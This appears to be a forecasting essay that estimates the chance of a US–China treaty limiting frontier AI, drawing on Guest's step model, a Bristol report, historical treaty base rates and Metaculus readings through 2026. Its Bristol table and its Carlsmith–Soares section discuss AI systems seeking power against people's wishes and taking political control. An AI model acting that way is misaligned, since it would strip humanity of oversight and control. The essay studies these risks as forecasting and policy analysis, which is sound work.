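A forecaster can estimate the chance of an AI treaty by listing the steps that lead to one and estimating the probability of each. Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, did this in 2023 for an agreement between the United States and China on training runs. The Bristol AI Safety Centre then took up a question he had left open. Neither gave an overall probability of an agreement, but multiplying their estimates gives about 16%, with no deadline. A small sample of past treaties suggests about an 18% chance that a treaty is signed before 2030, or 5% if it must be strict enough to count as a strong regime.

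### Guest's three steps

Guest's agreement comes close to a strong regime. It would forbid training runs likely to produce powerful misaligned systems, using proxies for danger such as the size of the run. Inspectors and mechanisms built into chips would check compliance, and members would keep AI chips from non-member countries. Guest thought it at least 40% likely that such an agreement would start as something less formal than a treaty, so some of the outcomes he had in mind might not be binding.

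The first step is a risk awareness moment, which Guest defined as a point after which concern about extreme AI risk is so high among the relevant people that "extreme measures to reduce these risks become possible, though not inevitable". A warning event, an influential speech or a slow shift in opinion can bring one about. He thought it 90% likely that his agreement would require such a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and 60% likely that it would also require one among the public. One worried country might be enough, because it could offer the other something in return for joining.

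The second step is serious negotiation. Guest assumed that elites and the public in both countries had become worried, and that at least ten specialists were working full-time to bring the agreement about. He gave a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would informally agree on what they wanted and, if they did, a 70% chance that they would negotiate seriously with China. Multiplying these gives 42%, which he rounded to 40%. He defined negotiations as serious if they would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe or a point of no return came first. The 70% looks high because, under this definition, it must already account for the risk that the two sides fail to agree on inspections.

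The third step is the time it takes to negotiate. Here Guest used history, averaging five groups of past agreements.

| Past agreements | Weight | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear arms control | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on key types of nuclear weapon | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
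| Security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is 4.5 years, but it falls to 3.3 without the inspection agreements. Those agreements differ from the other four groups because the countries had already joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and were settling how inspectors would check them. Guest lowered the estimate to about four years between the risk awareness moment and signature, with a 90% range of two to eight, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to hurry.

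All five groups consist of agreements that states completed, so the four-year average doesn't measure how often talks succeed. Guest looked hard for data on the share of proposed agreements that states conclude, but found none. His 60% and 70% estimates therefore rest on judgement. He also left out the chance that a risk awareness moment would come, and how much time would remain after it.

### The Bristol forecast

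The Bristol report tried to fill that gap. It used Guest's agreement and his definition of a risk awareness moment but considered only policy elites. It excluded the public because researchers disagree about how much public opinion affects American policy, and because polls on AI risk in China are scarce.

| Input | Bristol estimate in 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| A risk awareness moment is already happening in the United States | 44% |
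| The same in China | 57% (54% in the report's summary) |
| A moment occurs by 2026, if it is still to come | 60% |
| Time from the moment to an agreement | About 4 years, following Guest |
| Time to put oversight into practice | 6–12 months |
| Economies become too dependent on AI to regulate it, about two years before transformative AI | 60–80% |
| Limits on computing stop mattering, within two years either side of transformative AI | 20–40% |
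| AI takes political control within a year of transformative AI | Over 80% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2045 |

Transformative AI here means software that could raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to more than 20%. The author concluded from these inputs that there was at least a 40% chance of having enough time to implement the agreement before it stopped being useful.

The Bristol author called the 40% a best guess and did not derive it from the inputs, but a rough calculation gives a similar figure. If the moment came in 2026, four years of talks and one year of setting up inspections would last until 2031. The agreement would have to be working about two years before transformative AI, so transformative AI would have to arrive after 2033. The author relied on a review of forecasts that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and 50% by 2045. A straight line between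 those points gives 26% by 2033, leaving 74% for later dates. Multiplying that by the 60% chance of a moment by 2026 gives about 44%.

The Bristol 40% is the chance that governments will have enough time to reach an agreement. They could have ten years to negotiate and spend them arguing, or never start. An estimate for the agreement itself has to multiply that 40% by something like Guest's 40% for serious negotiations, which gives 16%. Even that is probably too high, because Guest assumed a worried public and an organised campaign, and Bristol's estimate includes neither.

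### How the assumptions had fared by late 2026

The expected date for advanced AI has changed the most. In October 2026 the Metaculus crowd expected the first general AI system in November 2030. If that date also held for transformative AI, an agreement would have to be working by November 2028. The two governments would have to sign by May 2028 to allow six months for setting up inspections. That is 20 months after the company leaders' appeals of September 2026, which is less than the two years at the short end of Guest's range. General AI might take some years to transform the economy, which would leave more time. Still, the Bristol author was optimistic mainly because of scepticism about short timelines, and that reason is now much weaker.

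It is harder to tell whether a risk awareness moment has happened, because the definition has no resolution criteria. Guest defines it by whether extreme measures have become possible, and by December there was little sign of that among the people who would have to adopt them. The heads of the leading companies had become more worried, or at least said they had, and the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk. But the American president still rejected global rules, and neither government had proposed limits on its own laboratories.

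Chatham House, a London think tank, says enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries at present. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. The point about China is more serious, though an agreement based mostly on counting chips would need less of that access. The point about the United States overlooks the fact that American law cannot slow down a Chinese laboratory. Guest's 40% assumes both countries are already alarmed, so their present reluctance is mainly evidence against the first step.

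This estimate makes the generous assumption that the moment came in September 2026. Guest modeled negotiating time as roughly lognormal, which makes long delays more common than equally large savings. With a median of four years and a 90% range of two to eight, the chance of a signature before 2030 is about 32%, given serious negotiations. Multiplying by 42% gives roughly 14%. If there is only an even chance that the moment came, the figure is 7%, plus a little for the chance that it comes later. In June, Metaculus users gave a 12% chance that a much looser treaty would be signed.

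### What warning events have led to

The 2023 workshop and the foreign-policy survey both found that experts expect an accident to make regulation or cooperation easier, but the historical record is mixed.

Chernobyl is the best case for this view. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and within five months states had concluded two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. The fallout had crossed borders, and its source was clear. The Soviet Union was already a member of the IAEA, whose staff knew both reactors and treaty drafting.

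Other warning events led to much less. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 changed American regulation but produced no treaty. Fukushima in 2011 had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and governments responded with a non-binding action plan. After COVID-19, governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. The 2025 agreement has no direct enforcement authority, and the United States is not taking part.

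The Chernobyl conventions required governments to warn each other and made it easier to send help, much like the US–China channel for AI incidents. They did not limit anyone's reactors. An AI disaster could therefore produce a quick and binding agreement that did not restrict frontier development.

Ozone is the more encouraging precedent, because states agreed to real restrictions two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. But the discovery sped up talks that had begun in 1982, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that caused the damage. AI has no comparable negotiation to speed up, no international agency with the IAEA's standing, and no harmless substitute for a frontier model. An AI accident might also be harder to trace than fallout, since the cause could be the model, its operator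 or an outside attacker. Drafts such as the conditional treaty from Scholefield and colleagues, which starts with measures that governments could apply immediately and adapts as research advances, would at least give diplomats a text to work from.

### How long four treaties took

A reference class can also include the treaties that forecasters most often compare with AI, with dates for each stage.

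| Treaty | Subject formally raised | Detailed proposal | Open for signature | In force | Years from raising to signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 17 October 1958 | 17 August 1965 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 9.7 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 6 August 1968 | 10 July 1969 | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | 3.7 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 18 April 1984 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | About 24.5 |
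| Montreal Protocol | January 1982 | 1983 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 5.7 |

The first column involves some judgement. In 1958, Ireland's foreign minister put forward a draft resolution that would only have created a committee to study the spread of nuclear weapons (Aiken, 1958). Seven years later, the United States submitted the first draft treaty devoted to the subject, according to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Договор о нераспространении ядерного оружия, 1968 год* (2012), an official history in Russian. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (Non-Proliferation Treaty or NPT)* gives the same dates for signature and entry into force.

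For biological weapons, Tuzmukhamedov's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* lists documents going back to a Hungarian draft resolution of November 1966 on the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons. The table starts from the first one on biological weapons alone, a British working paper of August 1968. Starting from 1966 would add less than two years. After the British paper, negotiators spent three years arguing over whether to ban chemical and biological weapons together. They reached a treaty by leaving out chemical weapons, and it has no verification system.

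The chemical weapons treaty took another two decades. Chemical weapons had been on the Geneva disarmament agenda since 1968, according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a guide from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and a British draft had proposed a ban on developing them as early as 1933. The Soviet Union immediately dismissed the American draft of 1984, but it still became the basis for the talks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline*. A hostile first reaction, like Beijing's to the idea of an AI slowdown, therefore does not rule out a treaty, though this one took almost nine more years to reach signature. UNIDIR notes that the main structure barely changed after 1984, while negotiators considerably modified the technical annexes. The dates for signature and entry into force come from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

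The first expert meeting on ozone took place in Stockholm in January 1982, according to the UN Environment Programme, which also lists the draft convention that Finland, Norway and Sweden brought to that session. *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the negotiations, dates the first specific proposal to control CFCs to 1983. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* gives the last two dates.

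Most of the delay in negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention came before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a text. The two countries submitted matching drafts of the first treaty in August 1967 and of the second in August 1971, and signing began ten and eight months later, respectively. For AI, matching drafts from the United States and China would be a far better sign of a coming treaty than another summit declaration.

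### From dates to a probability

The comparison with these four should also include two efforts that produced no treaty. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to own and control dangerous nuclear activities, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and in January 1952 the UN dissolved the commission responsible for it. Government experts began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in May 2014 and had not produced a treaty by December 2026.

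The simplest way to turn this record into a forecast is to divide the number of signed treaties by the total years of effort. The four successes took 43.6 years combined. The Baruch Plan adds 5.6 years and the autonomous weapons talks 12.6, for a total of 61.8. That gives 4 ÷ 61.8 ≈ 0.065 signatures per year. If the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one signature within *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.065*t*). About 3.1 years remain between early December 2026 and the start of 2030, so the chance is 1 − e^(−0.20) ≈ 18%.

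| What counts | Signatures | Years of effort | Yearly rate | Chance before 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The four treaties, without failures | 4 | 43.6 | 9.2% | 25% |
| The four treaties and two failures | 4 | 61.8 | 6.5% | 18% |
| The same, with two more failures | 4 | 75.8 | 5.3% | 15% |
| The first six efforts, with only the Chemical Weapons Convention as a success | 1 | 61.8 | 1.6% | 5% |

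Leaving out the failures raises the estimate from 18% to 25%. The third row adds two of them: the League of Nations' disarmament conference, which began in 1932 and broke up after about four years, and roughly ten years of unsuccessful work on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. People remember failed negotiations less well than treaties, so there are almost certainly other failures to add.

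The last row is the most relevant to a strong regime. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the superpowers keep their arsenals, compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention cannot be checked, and the Montreal Protocol relies largely on what governments report about themselves. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention made the major powers give up something of their own and let inspectors in. Counting the Montreal Protocol as strict enough would make two successes, or about 10%.

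All these figures are for signature. The four treaties entered into force an average of 2.6 years after signature, so an AI treaty with a typical delay would need to be signed by about June 2027 to be in force before 2030. At the 6.5% rate, the chance of meeting that deadline is 3%. Guest was much more hopeful about this stage, giving a 70% chance that countries would have his agreement in force, or mostly follow it informally, within six months of signing. All four treaties took at least 15 months to enter into force.

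The calculation also starts counting time toward an AI treaty immediately, although neither the United States nor China has formally proposed one that limits frontier development. If one of them did so at the start of 2028, two years would remain and the chance would fall from 18% to 12%. If the chance of such a proposal were only 50%, the overall chance would be 6%.

### How much a base rate can tell

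With only four signatures, a standard 90% interval for the yearly rate would run from about 2% to 15%, or a 7% to 37% chance of a treaty before 2030, even if these were exactly the right cases. The choice of cases adds more uncertainty. Arms control between Washington and Moscow is an obvious omission, and adding two such treaties at Guest's average of 3.4 years each would raise the 18% estimate back to 24%. A constant rate is also unrealistic, since the chance of a treaty jumps once the main rivals submit the same text.

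A more basic objection is that AI has no true precedent. Private companies build it for profit, and it is useful in almost every industry, while few people outside the military had a use for nerve gas. A model is also easier to copy than a missile. AI changes within months, while the final negotiations on chemical weapons alone lasted 12 years, by UNODA's count. Most of these differences make a treaty harder, but the fear that an AI system could turn on its own builders may make one easier.

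All of this is true, and it is a good reason not to treat 18% or 5% as a forecast. But the base rate still shows how far a forecast made on other grounds departs from precedent. A 60% chance of a signature before 2030 implies a yearly rate of 30%, between four and five times the rate for the six efforts above. That forecast needs an explanation of why AI diplomacy would move so much faster than nuclear or chemical diplomacy. A 1% chance implies a rate about one-twentieth of the historical one, which also needs an explanation, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several of these treaties during the Cold War.

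## Whether the turn from safety to competitiveness moved the forecasts

The forecasts give little support to the common claim that the Paris summit lowered the odds of binding coordination on AI. In October 2024, four months before the summit, Metaculus showed a 20% chance that the United States and China would be party to a treaty on AI development before 2030. In July 2025, five months after the summit, the chance was 19%. It fell to 16% later that year, close to the level expected from the passage of time alone. The forecast chance that the two countries would sign such a treaty fell much further, but most of that fall is hard to attribute to Paris.

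### No baseline for Bletchley

Testing whether an event moved a forecast requires forecasts from before and after it, on the same question with the same deadline. The Metaculus question about being party to a treaty cannot be used to test the effect of the Bletchley summit, because it opened on 12 March 2024, four months after the summit.

Other questions were open in November 2023, but their available readings start too late. The earliest reading for the question on an IAEA-style agency is from December 2024. Metaculus has asked since November 2021 whether the US will sign a ban on autonomous weapons, which is long enough to cover every summit, but the only dated reading available is from October 2025. Metaculus plots each forecast over time, so its records could fill some of these gaps.

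The May 2023 workshop cannot substitute for the missing baseline, because its forecasters and the treaty they considered differed from those in the Metaculus forecasts. Workshop participants gave a 16% chance of a US–China transparency treaty by 2030. Comparing that with the 35% that Metaculus users gave for signature in December 2024 would suggest that Bletchley and Seoul doubled the odds. The summits would seem to have hardly mattered if the 16% were compared instead with the 20% for being party to a treaty.

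### How far a forecast falls when nothing happens

The forecast probability of a treaty by a fixed date should fall gradually even if forecasters learn nothing new, because each month without a treaty leaves less time for one. We can estimate the size of this decline by assuming that the chance of a treaty is the same every year.

In mid-October 2024, 5.2 years were left before 1 January 2030, and a 20% forecast meant an 80% chance of reaching that date without a treaty. By mid-August 2025, 4.4 years were left, and at the same yearly odds the chance of no treaty was 0.8^(4.4/5.2) ≈ 0.83. The forecast should therefore have fallen to about 17% even without bad news.

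Each deadline appears to be the start of the named year, because Metaculus resolved the 2025 option on 1 January 2025. The question's title leaves this unclear, since "in the following years" could include 2030 itself. If the deadline were the end of 2030, the no-news figure would be 18% instead of 17%.

| US and China party to a treaty | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
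| October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| July 2025, no-news figure | 17% | 28% | 36% |
| July 2025, observed | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| August 2025, no-news figure | 17% | 28% | – |
| August–October 2025, observed | 16% | 25% | – |

In July 2025, the observed figures were all above the no-news figures. The forecast for 2040 had risen by three points over a period that included Trump's election, his inauguration and the Paris summit. The last readings from Metaculus are one point below the no-news figure for 2030 and three points below the one for 2035. The date of these readings is uncertain, but dating them to mid-October instead of mid-August lowers the no-news figures by less than a point.

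Assuming a constant rate probably overstates time decay. Governments need years to negotiate a treaty, so most of the 20% should have been for 2027 or later. If none of it was for the first year, time decay would explain none of the four-point drop by August 2025. But four points is a small drop for a crowd of 22, and it doesn't appear in the July reading, five months after Paris.

### The larger fall in the signature forecast

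The signature question has a forecast from 22 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. Each no-news figure in this table starts from the previous observed forecast.

| US and China sign a treaty | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| August–October 2025, no-news figure | 31–32% | 56–57% | 69–70% |
| August–October 2025, observed | 26% | 40% | 50% |
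| June 2026, no-news figure | 22% | 37–38% | 48% |
| June 2026, observed | 12% | 36% | 45% |

Time decay explains very little of the fall in 2025. For 2035, it accounts for two or three points out of 19.

If the fall was a reaction to Paris, it is also odd that the forecasts fell more for later years. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a change in his administration's attitude should mainly reduce the chance of a treaty before 2030. In January 2025, the Metaculus figures implied a 37% chance of a signature between 2030 and 2034 if none had been signed before 2030 (24 ÷ 65). By the autumn, that chance had halved to 19% (14 ÷ 74), while the forecast for 2030 was only about a sixth below its no-news figure.

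New forecasters could explain all of this. The crowd grew from 19 to 26, and the median of 19 forecasts is the tenth lowest. If seven sceptics joined with very low forecasts, the new median would be halfway between the sixth and seventh lowest of the original forecasts. If those two were around 40%, the forecast for 2035 would fall from 59% to 40% without anyone changing their mind. Metaculus gives recent entries extra weight, so fewer than seven might be enough.

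The fall between autumn 2025 and June 2026 looks more like a response to politics. The forecast for 2030 dropped to 12%, ten points below its no-news figure, while the forecast for 2035 almost exactly matched its no-news figure. The implied chance of a signature between 2030 and 2034, if there had been none before, rose from 19% to 27%. Forecasters had moved probability from the years before 2030 to the years after, as they would if they had concluded that the present governments would not sign a treaty.

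This is the best evidence that the turn to competitiveness lowered the odds of an agreement. But it comes from about 30 people and appears at least six months after Paris. By then the United States had published its AI Action Plan, and its delegation in New Delhi had rejected global governance of AI altogether.

### The election, the Action Plan and export controls

The timing of the 2024 election does not fit well as an explanation for lower treaty odds. Metaculus already showed 35%, 58% and 70% for the three signature deadlines in December 2024, a month after Trump won, and those figures had barely changed two days after his inauguration. Forecasters had either taken the election into account by December or not yet reacted to it.

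The Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons, issued eleven days after the election, may also have offset the election's effect on the forecasts. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the statement the most significant advance in talks whose results had otherwise been modest. No October forecast for the signature question is available, so it is unclear whether the two events cancelled out.

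The Action Plan of July 2025 fits better. The forecast for being party to a treaty before 2030 was still 19% that month and 16% at the next reading. Time decay explains at most one of those three points. The forecast for 2035 fell from 30% to 25%, also mostly for reasons other than time decay. The plan made competition with China official policy, which gave forecasters a clearer reason to update than a speech in Paris. But it is only the best-known event in the one to three months between readings, and a couple of new forecasters could have had the same effect.

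Export controls are harder to interpret, because American policy moved in both directions. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow them. The controls can also both hurt and help the chances of a treaty, because they make China distrust American motives but give the United States something to offer in return for limits on development.

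People who want talks to succeed tend to worry more about the distrust. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise both governments to keep export controls off the agenda of their AI dialogue. No forecast isolates the effect of the controls. A forecasting question conditional on tightening or loosening them would be more useful than another estimate of the odds of a treaty.

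The readings may also be flat simply because users didn't update their forecasts. If users enter 20% and never return, the community prediction stays near 20% whatever happens, while the no-news figure gradually falls below it. The July 2025 readings for 2030 and 2035 look much like this. The rise for 2040 shows that at least one user had changed a forecast or joined, but the others may not have looked at the question since the Paris summit. A flat line is therefore weak evidence that forecasters considered the summit and decided it was unimportant.

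### Pauses and promises by companies

Forecasts of what companies will do in the short term can change a lot without being much evidence about treaties. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) asked whether the companies would commit to constrain their systems' capabilities before 2026. In June 2025, 58 forecasters gave it a 10% chance. By November, with only one more forecaster, the forecast had fallen to 0.5%.

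Even without a collapse in confidence, a constant rate would have taken the forecast down to 2% or 3% by then. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The forecast chance that one of the three companies would pause large training runs before 2026 fell from 2.5% in June to 0.1% in November, while a constant rate would have given about 0.6%.

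Manifold has a copy of this pause question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, but its saved pages don't reliably show whether the odds rose or fell after Paris. The page dated 23 February 2025 has a price of 4%, and the page dated 24 May has 12%. The February page lists 59 traders and Ṁ14,000 of trading, while the May page lists 57 traders and Ṁ9,225. These totals normally only grow, so at least one of the dates is probably wrong and the price may have fallen from 12% to 4%. Even a correctly dated rise would be weak evidence about what states will do, because a pause of any length by one company would count.

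One long-term forecast about companies did fall substantially in 2025. On Metaculus, the probability that every frontier laboratory will be collaborating with at least one other on safety or alignment research on 1 January 2030 fell from 16% in June to 7% in November. Time decay does not apply in the usual way, because the question concerns what laboratories are doing on that day, and a collaboration that began earlier would count only if it lasted. The forecast on what is very probably the same question had risen to 11% by June 2026, before the company leaders endorsed pacing in September.

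After those endorsements, the clearest sign of a change came from Polymarket, where traders put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing training by the end of October. 24/7 Wall St. said people had considered this scenario fringe just months before, but gave no earlier price.

Even a real jump in the odds of a pause would change the odds of a treaty much less. Suppose a treaty had a 10% chance without a pause and a 20% chance with one. If the chance of a pause rose from zero to 40%, the treaty forecast should rise only from 10% to 14% (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20%). A pause would lower the odds of a treaty if it persuaded the US government that companies could regulate themselves.

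The same applies to talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want the US–China dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without arms-control-style negotiations. If the dialogue succeeded on those terms, a forecast of talks would be correct, but a treaty might be no closer.

### What a reading after September would have to show

No forecasts on the treaty questions are available from after September 2026, so nobody can yet tell from them whether that month's events changed the odds. The June forecasts still allow a test, because they imply what each probability should have been by early December if forecasters had learned nothing new.

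| Outcome | Deadline | June 2026 | No-news figure, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Before 2030 | 12% | 10% |
| The same | Before 2035 | 36% | 34% |
| The US and China agree to limit frontier AI development | Before 2029 | 9% | 7% |
| The US and China sign a treaty limiting AGI | Before 2030 | 5% | 4% |

The third row is the best test because Metaculus had 144 forecasters on that question. An unchanged 9% in December would mean that forecasters had become slightly more optimistic, but the difference would be too small to interpret. The forecast for an autonomous weapons ban moved by two points in one week of October 2025, without any summit. A forecast in the middle teens would be much harder to dismiss.

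When the forecast was read also matters. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported the agreement on 28 September, about two weeks after the company leaders' appeals. A reading taken after both events would mix their effects unless somebody had also recorded the forecast in between.

Commentary from September suggests a large jump is unlikely. Before the talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, saw an opening for the two countries to discuss losing control of AI models but wrote that no one should expect a treaty. Four days after the dialogue was announced, ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that analysts saw a shared risk and continuing competition, roughly as they had before.

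### Reasons that forecasters gave

Forecasters' own explanations would be better evidence than the timing, but few have written any. In autumn 2025, the question on being party to a treaty had three comments and the signature question had one. The Metaculus question on a treaty limiting AGI is a better source because it had 21 comments in June 2026.

The leading user arguments on the Metaculus forecast for a new AI safety organisation do not mention Bletchley, Paris or the talks between Trump and Xi. They do cite American opposition, which was evident in Paris, but forecasters could have learned about it from many other events.

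A much larger group of forecasters cited specific news, all of it about U.S. domestic policy. In mid-2026, the 820 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance for 2026 at 21%. Their leading reason for a higher forecast was a report that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model, and their leading reason for a lower one was a watered-down executive order. This suggests that forecasters do update on policy news when a question attracts enough of them.

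### Whether forecasters discounted the summits or reacted too slowly

Forecasters had good reasons to ignore what governments said at summits. The Bletchley summit created no obligations for the Paris summit to remove, and in late 2024 the crowd already thought a treaty by 2030 was unlikely. A government's refusal to sign a voluntary statement is also weak evidence about whether it will sign a treaty, because governments that eventually sign are often uncooperative beforehand.

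Suppose, for illustration, that a snub like the one in Paris had a 60% chance of happening if a treaty was coming by 2030, and an 80% chance if it was not. A forecaster who started at 20% should then move to 0.2 × 0.6 ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 16%. That four-point fall is about the smallest that a crowd of 22 could reveal. To cut the forecast to 10%, the snub would have to be more than twice as likely without a treaty on the way as with one. If forecasters were paying attention, the lack of movement in their forecasts is evidence against an effect that large, but not against a modest one.

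The same flat forecasts could also mean that forecasters reacted too slowly. Between October 2024 and July 2025, the United States elected a president who opposed international AI rules, and his government refused to sign the Paris statement, yet the forecast for being party to a treaty before 2030 fell by only one point. The signature forecast for 2030 did not drop sharply until the following year.

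A well-calibrated forecast can drift down as time passes, but any further change should be as likely to be up as down, because forecasters should already have accounted for what they could foresee. The signature forecast for 2030 twice in a row fell below the level expected from the passage of time alone, as would happen if forecasters took in bad news gradually. Two falls are weak evidence of this, however, and the number of forecasters grew before each one, so the newcomers may have contributed to the falls.

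Forecasters may also have been slow to notice good news. Two weeks before the dialogue, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that most people assumed cooperation with Beijing on frontier risks was impossible. She pointed out that American companies cite China as the reason they must race, although the strongest pressure on them seems to come from one another. If she is right, an agreement among a few American companies would remove more of that pressure than forecasters who focus on China expect.

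Nonzero's July 2026 article *The coming US-China rapprochement* gives another reason to expect faster change. It cites a commentator named Harris, who argues that American companies lose time when the government keeps a model off the market. If the government does this routinely, it needs a way to stop China from using that time to catch up. Harris sees only two ways to do so, an enforceable and verifiable treaty or action to "degrade, deter, disrupt" China's ability to build AI.

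On this view, tougher domestic policy in 2026 made a treaty more valuable to Washington, a change that forecasters would have missed if they looked only at its hostility to global rules. But the second option doesn't require China's agreement, and the United States had already chosen a mild version of it by restricting chip exports. Greater American caution could therefore raise the odds of both a treaty and a more aggressive technology war, and a forecast of the treaty alone would show only part of the change.

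## What the estimates imply for total catastrophe risk

Accounting for the treaty forecasts lowers the estimated total risk from AI only modestly. If there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance without a strong regime, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41.0%. A 16% chance of a regime that closes all five routes lowers the total to 34.4%, and a 5% chance lowers it to 38.9%. Even these reductions are too large if the regime comes late or misses some routes, or if forecasters had already included the chance of a regime in their risk estimates.

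### Many steps to disaster, or many ways to fail

An estimate of AI risk depends heavily on whether its author thinks disaster requires several things to happen or only one. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) treats disaster as the result of a series of steps. It covers AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help those plans, and outperform people at tasks that bring power. Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

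| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power against people's wishes are much easier to build than safe ones, and still tempting to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
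| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about a 5% risk of catastrophe. The product ranged from about 1% with low inputs to about 40% with high ones. Carlsmith called it a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the steps were false. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

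Nate Soares of MIRI thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gave the steps in a three-step version of the argument 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. Part of the disagreement is about AI itself, but Soares also objected to the method because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the product. Someone who gives every step 50% gets 12.5% after three steps and 1.6% after six, whatever the subject.

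Soares's own argument is disjunctive. He thinks that survival needs many things to go right and that any one failure could be enough for disaster. People need a workable plan for using advanced AI safely, they have to solve alignment in time, and the organisation that builds the AI has to be competent enough to notice danger and act on it. A forecaster who gives each of these a noncommittal 50% gets a 12.5% chance of survival and an 87.5% chance of disaster. If the forecaster instead broke disaster into three necessary steps and gave each 50%, the risk would be 12.5%.

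Carlsmith replied that some outcomes do require several things to happen, such as both winning the lottery and being struck by lightning. He also doubted that his premises missed many routes to disaster. But he agreed that it would help to look for factors that link the premises, such as the speed of AI progress or how competently civilisation responds.

Soares also accepts that the hurdles are linked. A world that clears one is more likely to clear the rest, so listing more hurdles cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that humanity is far more competent than he expects. He considers that chance small and puts the risk of ruin above 90%. A strong regime would be one form of this unexpected competence and could be a common defeater, a single development that makes every route to catastrophe less likely.

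Chains and alternatives can also appear in the same estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment as

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the chance of transformative AI and *p*₂ is the chance that it takes over. The takeover ends badly if the AI is misaligned (*p*₃) or if it is aligned but people cannot correct it (*p*₄). The expression simplifies to *p*₁*p*₂[1 − (1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)], where the bracket is the chance that a takeover ends badly. A treaty that halved the chance of a takeover would therefore halve the total risk. Halving only the chance of misalignment would reduce the risk by less than half, because people might still be unable to correct an aligned AI.

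### The total with and without a regime

If *n* routes are independent and route *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the world avoids all of them with probability (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*). The disjunctive risk total, the chance that at least one of them occurs, is

1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*)

where ∏ means that the terms are multiplied together. With five routes of 10% each, this is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41.0%. Simply adding them would give 50%, which counts futures with two catastrophes twice.

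Now suppose that a strong regime has probability *c* and removes a share *e* of each route's risk. The total becomes

*c*[1 − ∏(1 − (1 − *e*)*pᵢ*)] + (1 − *c*)[1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*)]

The first half covers futures with a regime, and the second half covers futures without one. Each *pᵢ* must be the risk of that route if there is no regime.

| Chance of a regime | Removes all of each risk | Removes half | Removes a quarter |
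| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 38.9% | 40.0% | 40.5% |
| 16% | 34.4% | 38.0% | 39.6% |
| 35% | 26.6% | 34.5% | 37.9% |

The three probabilities are close to Metaculus forecasts for a US–China treaty limiting AGI before 2030 (5%), for the two countries being party to a looser treaty by then (16%) and for them signing one before 2035 (about 35%). None of these forecasts is for a strong regime.

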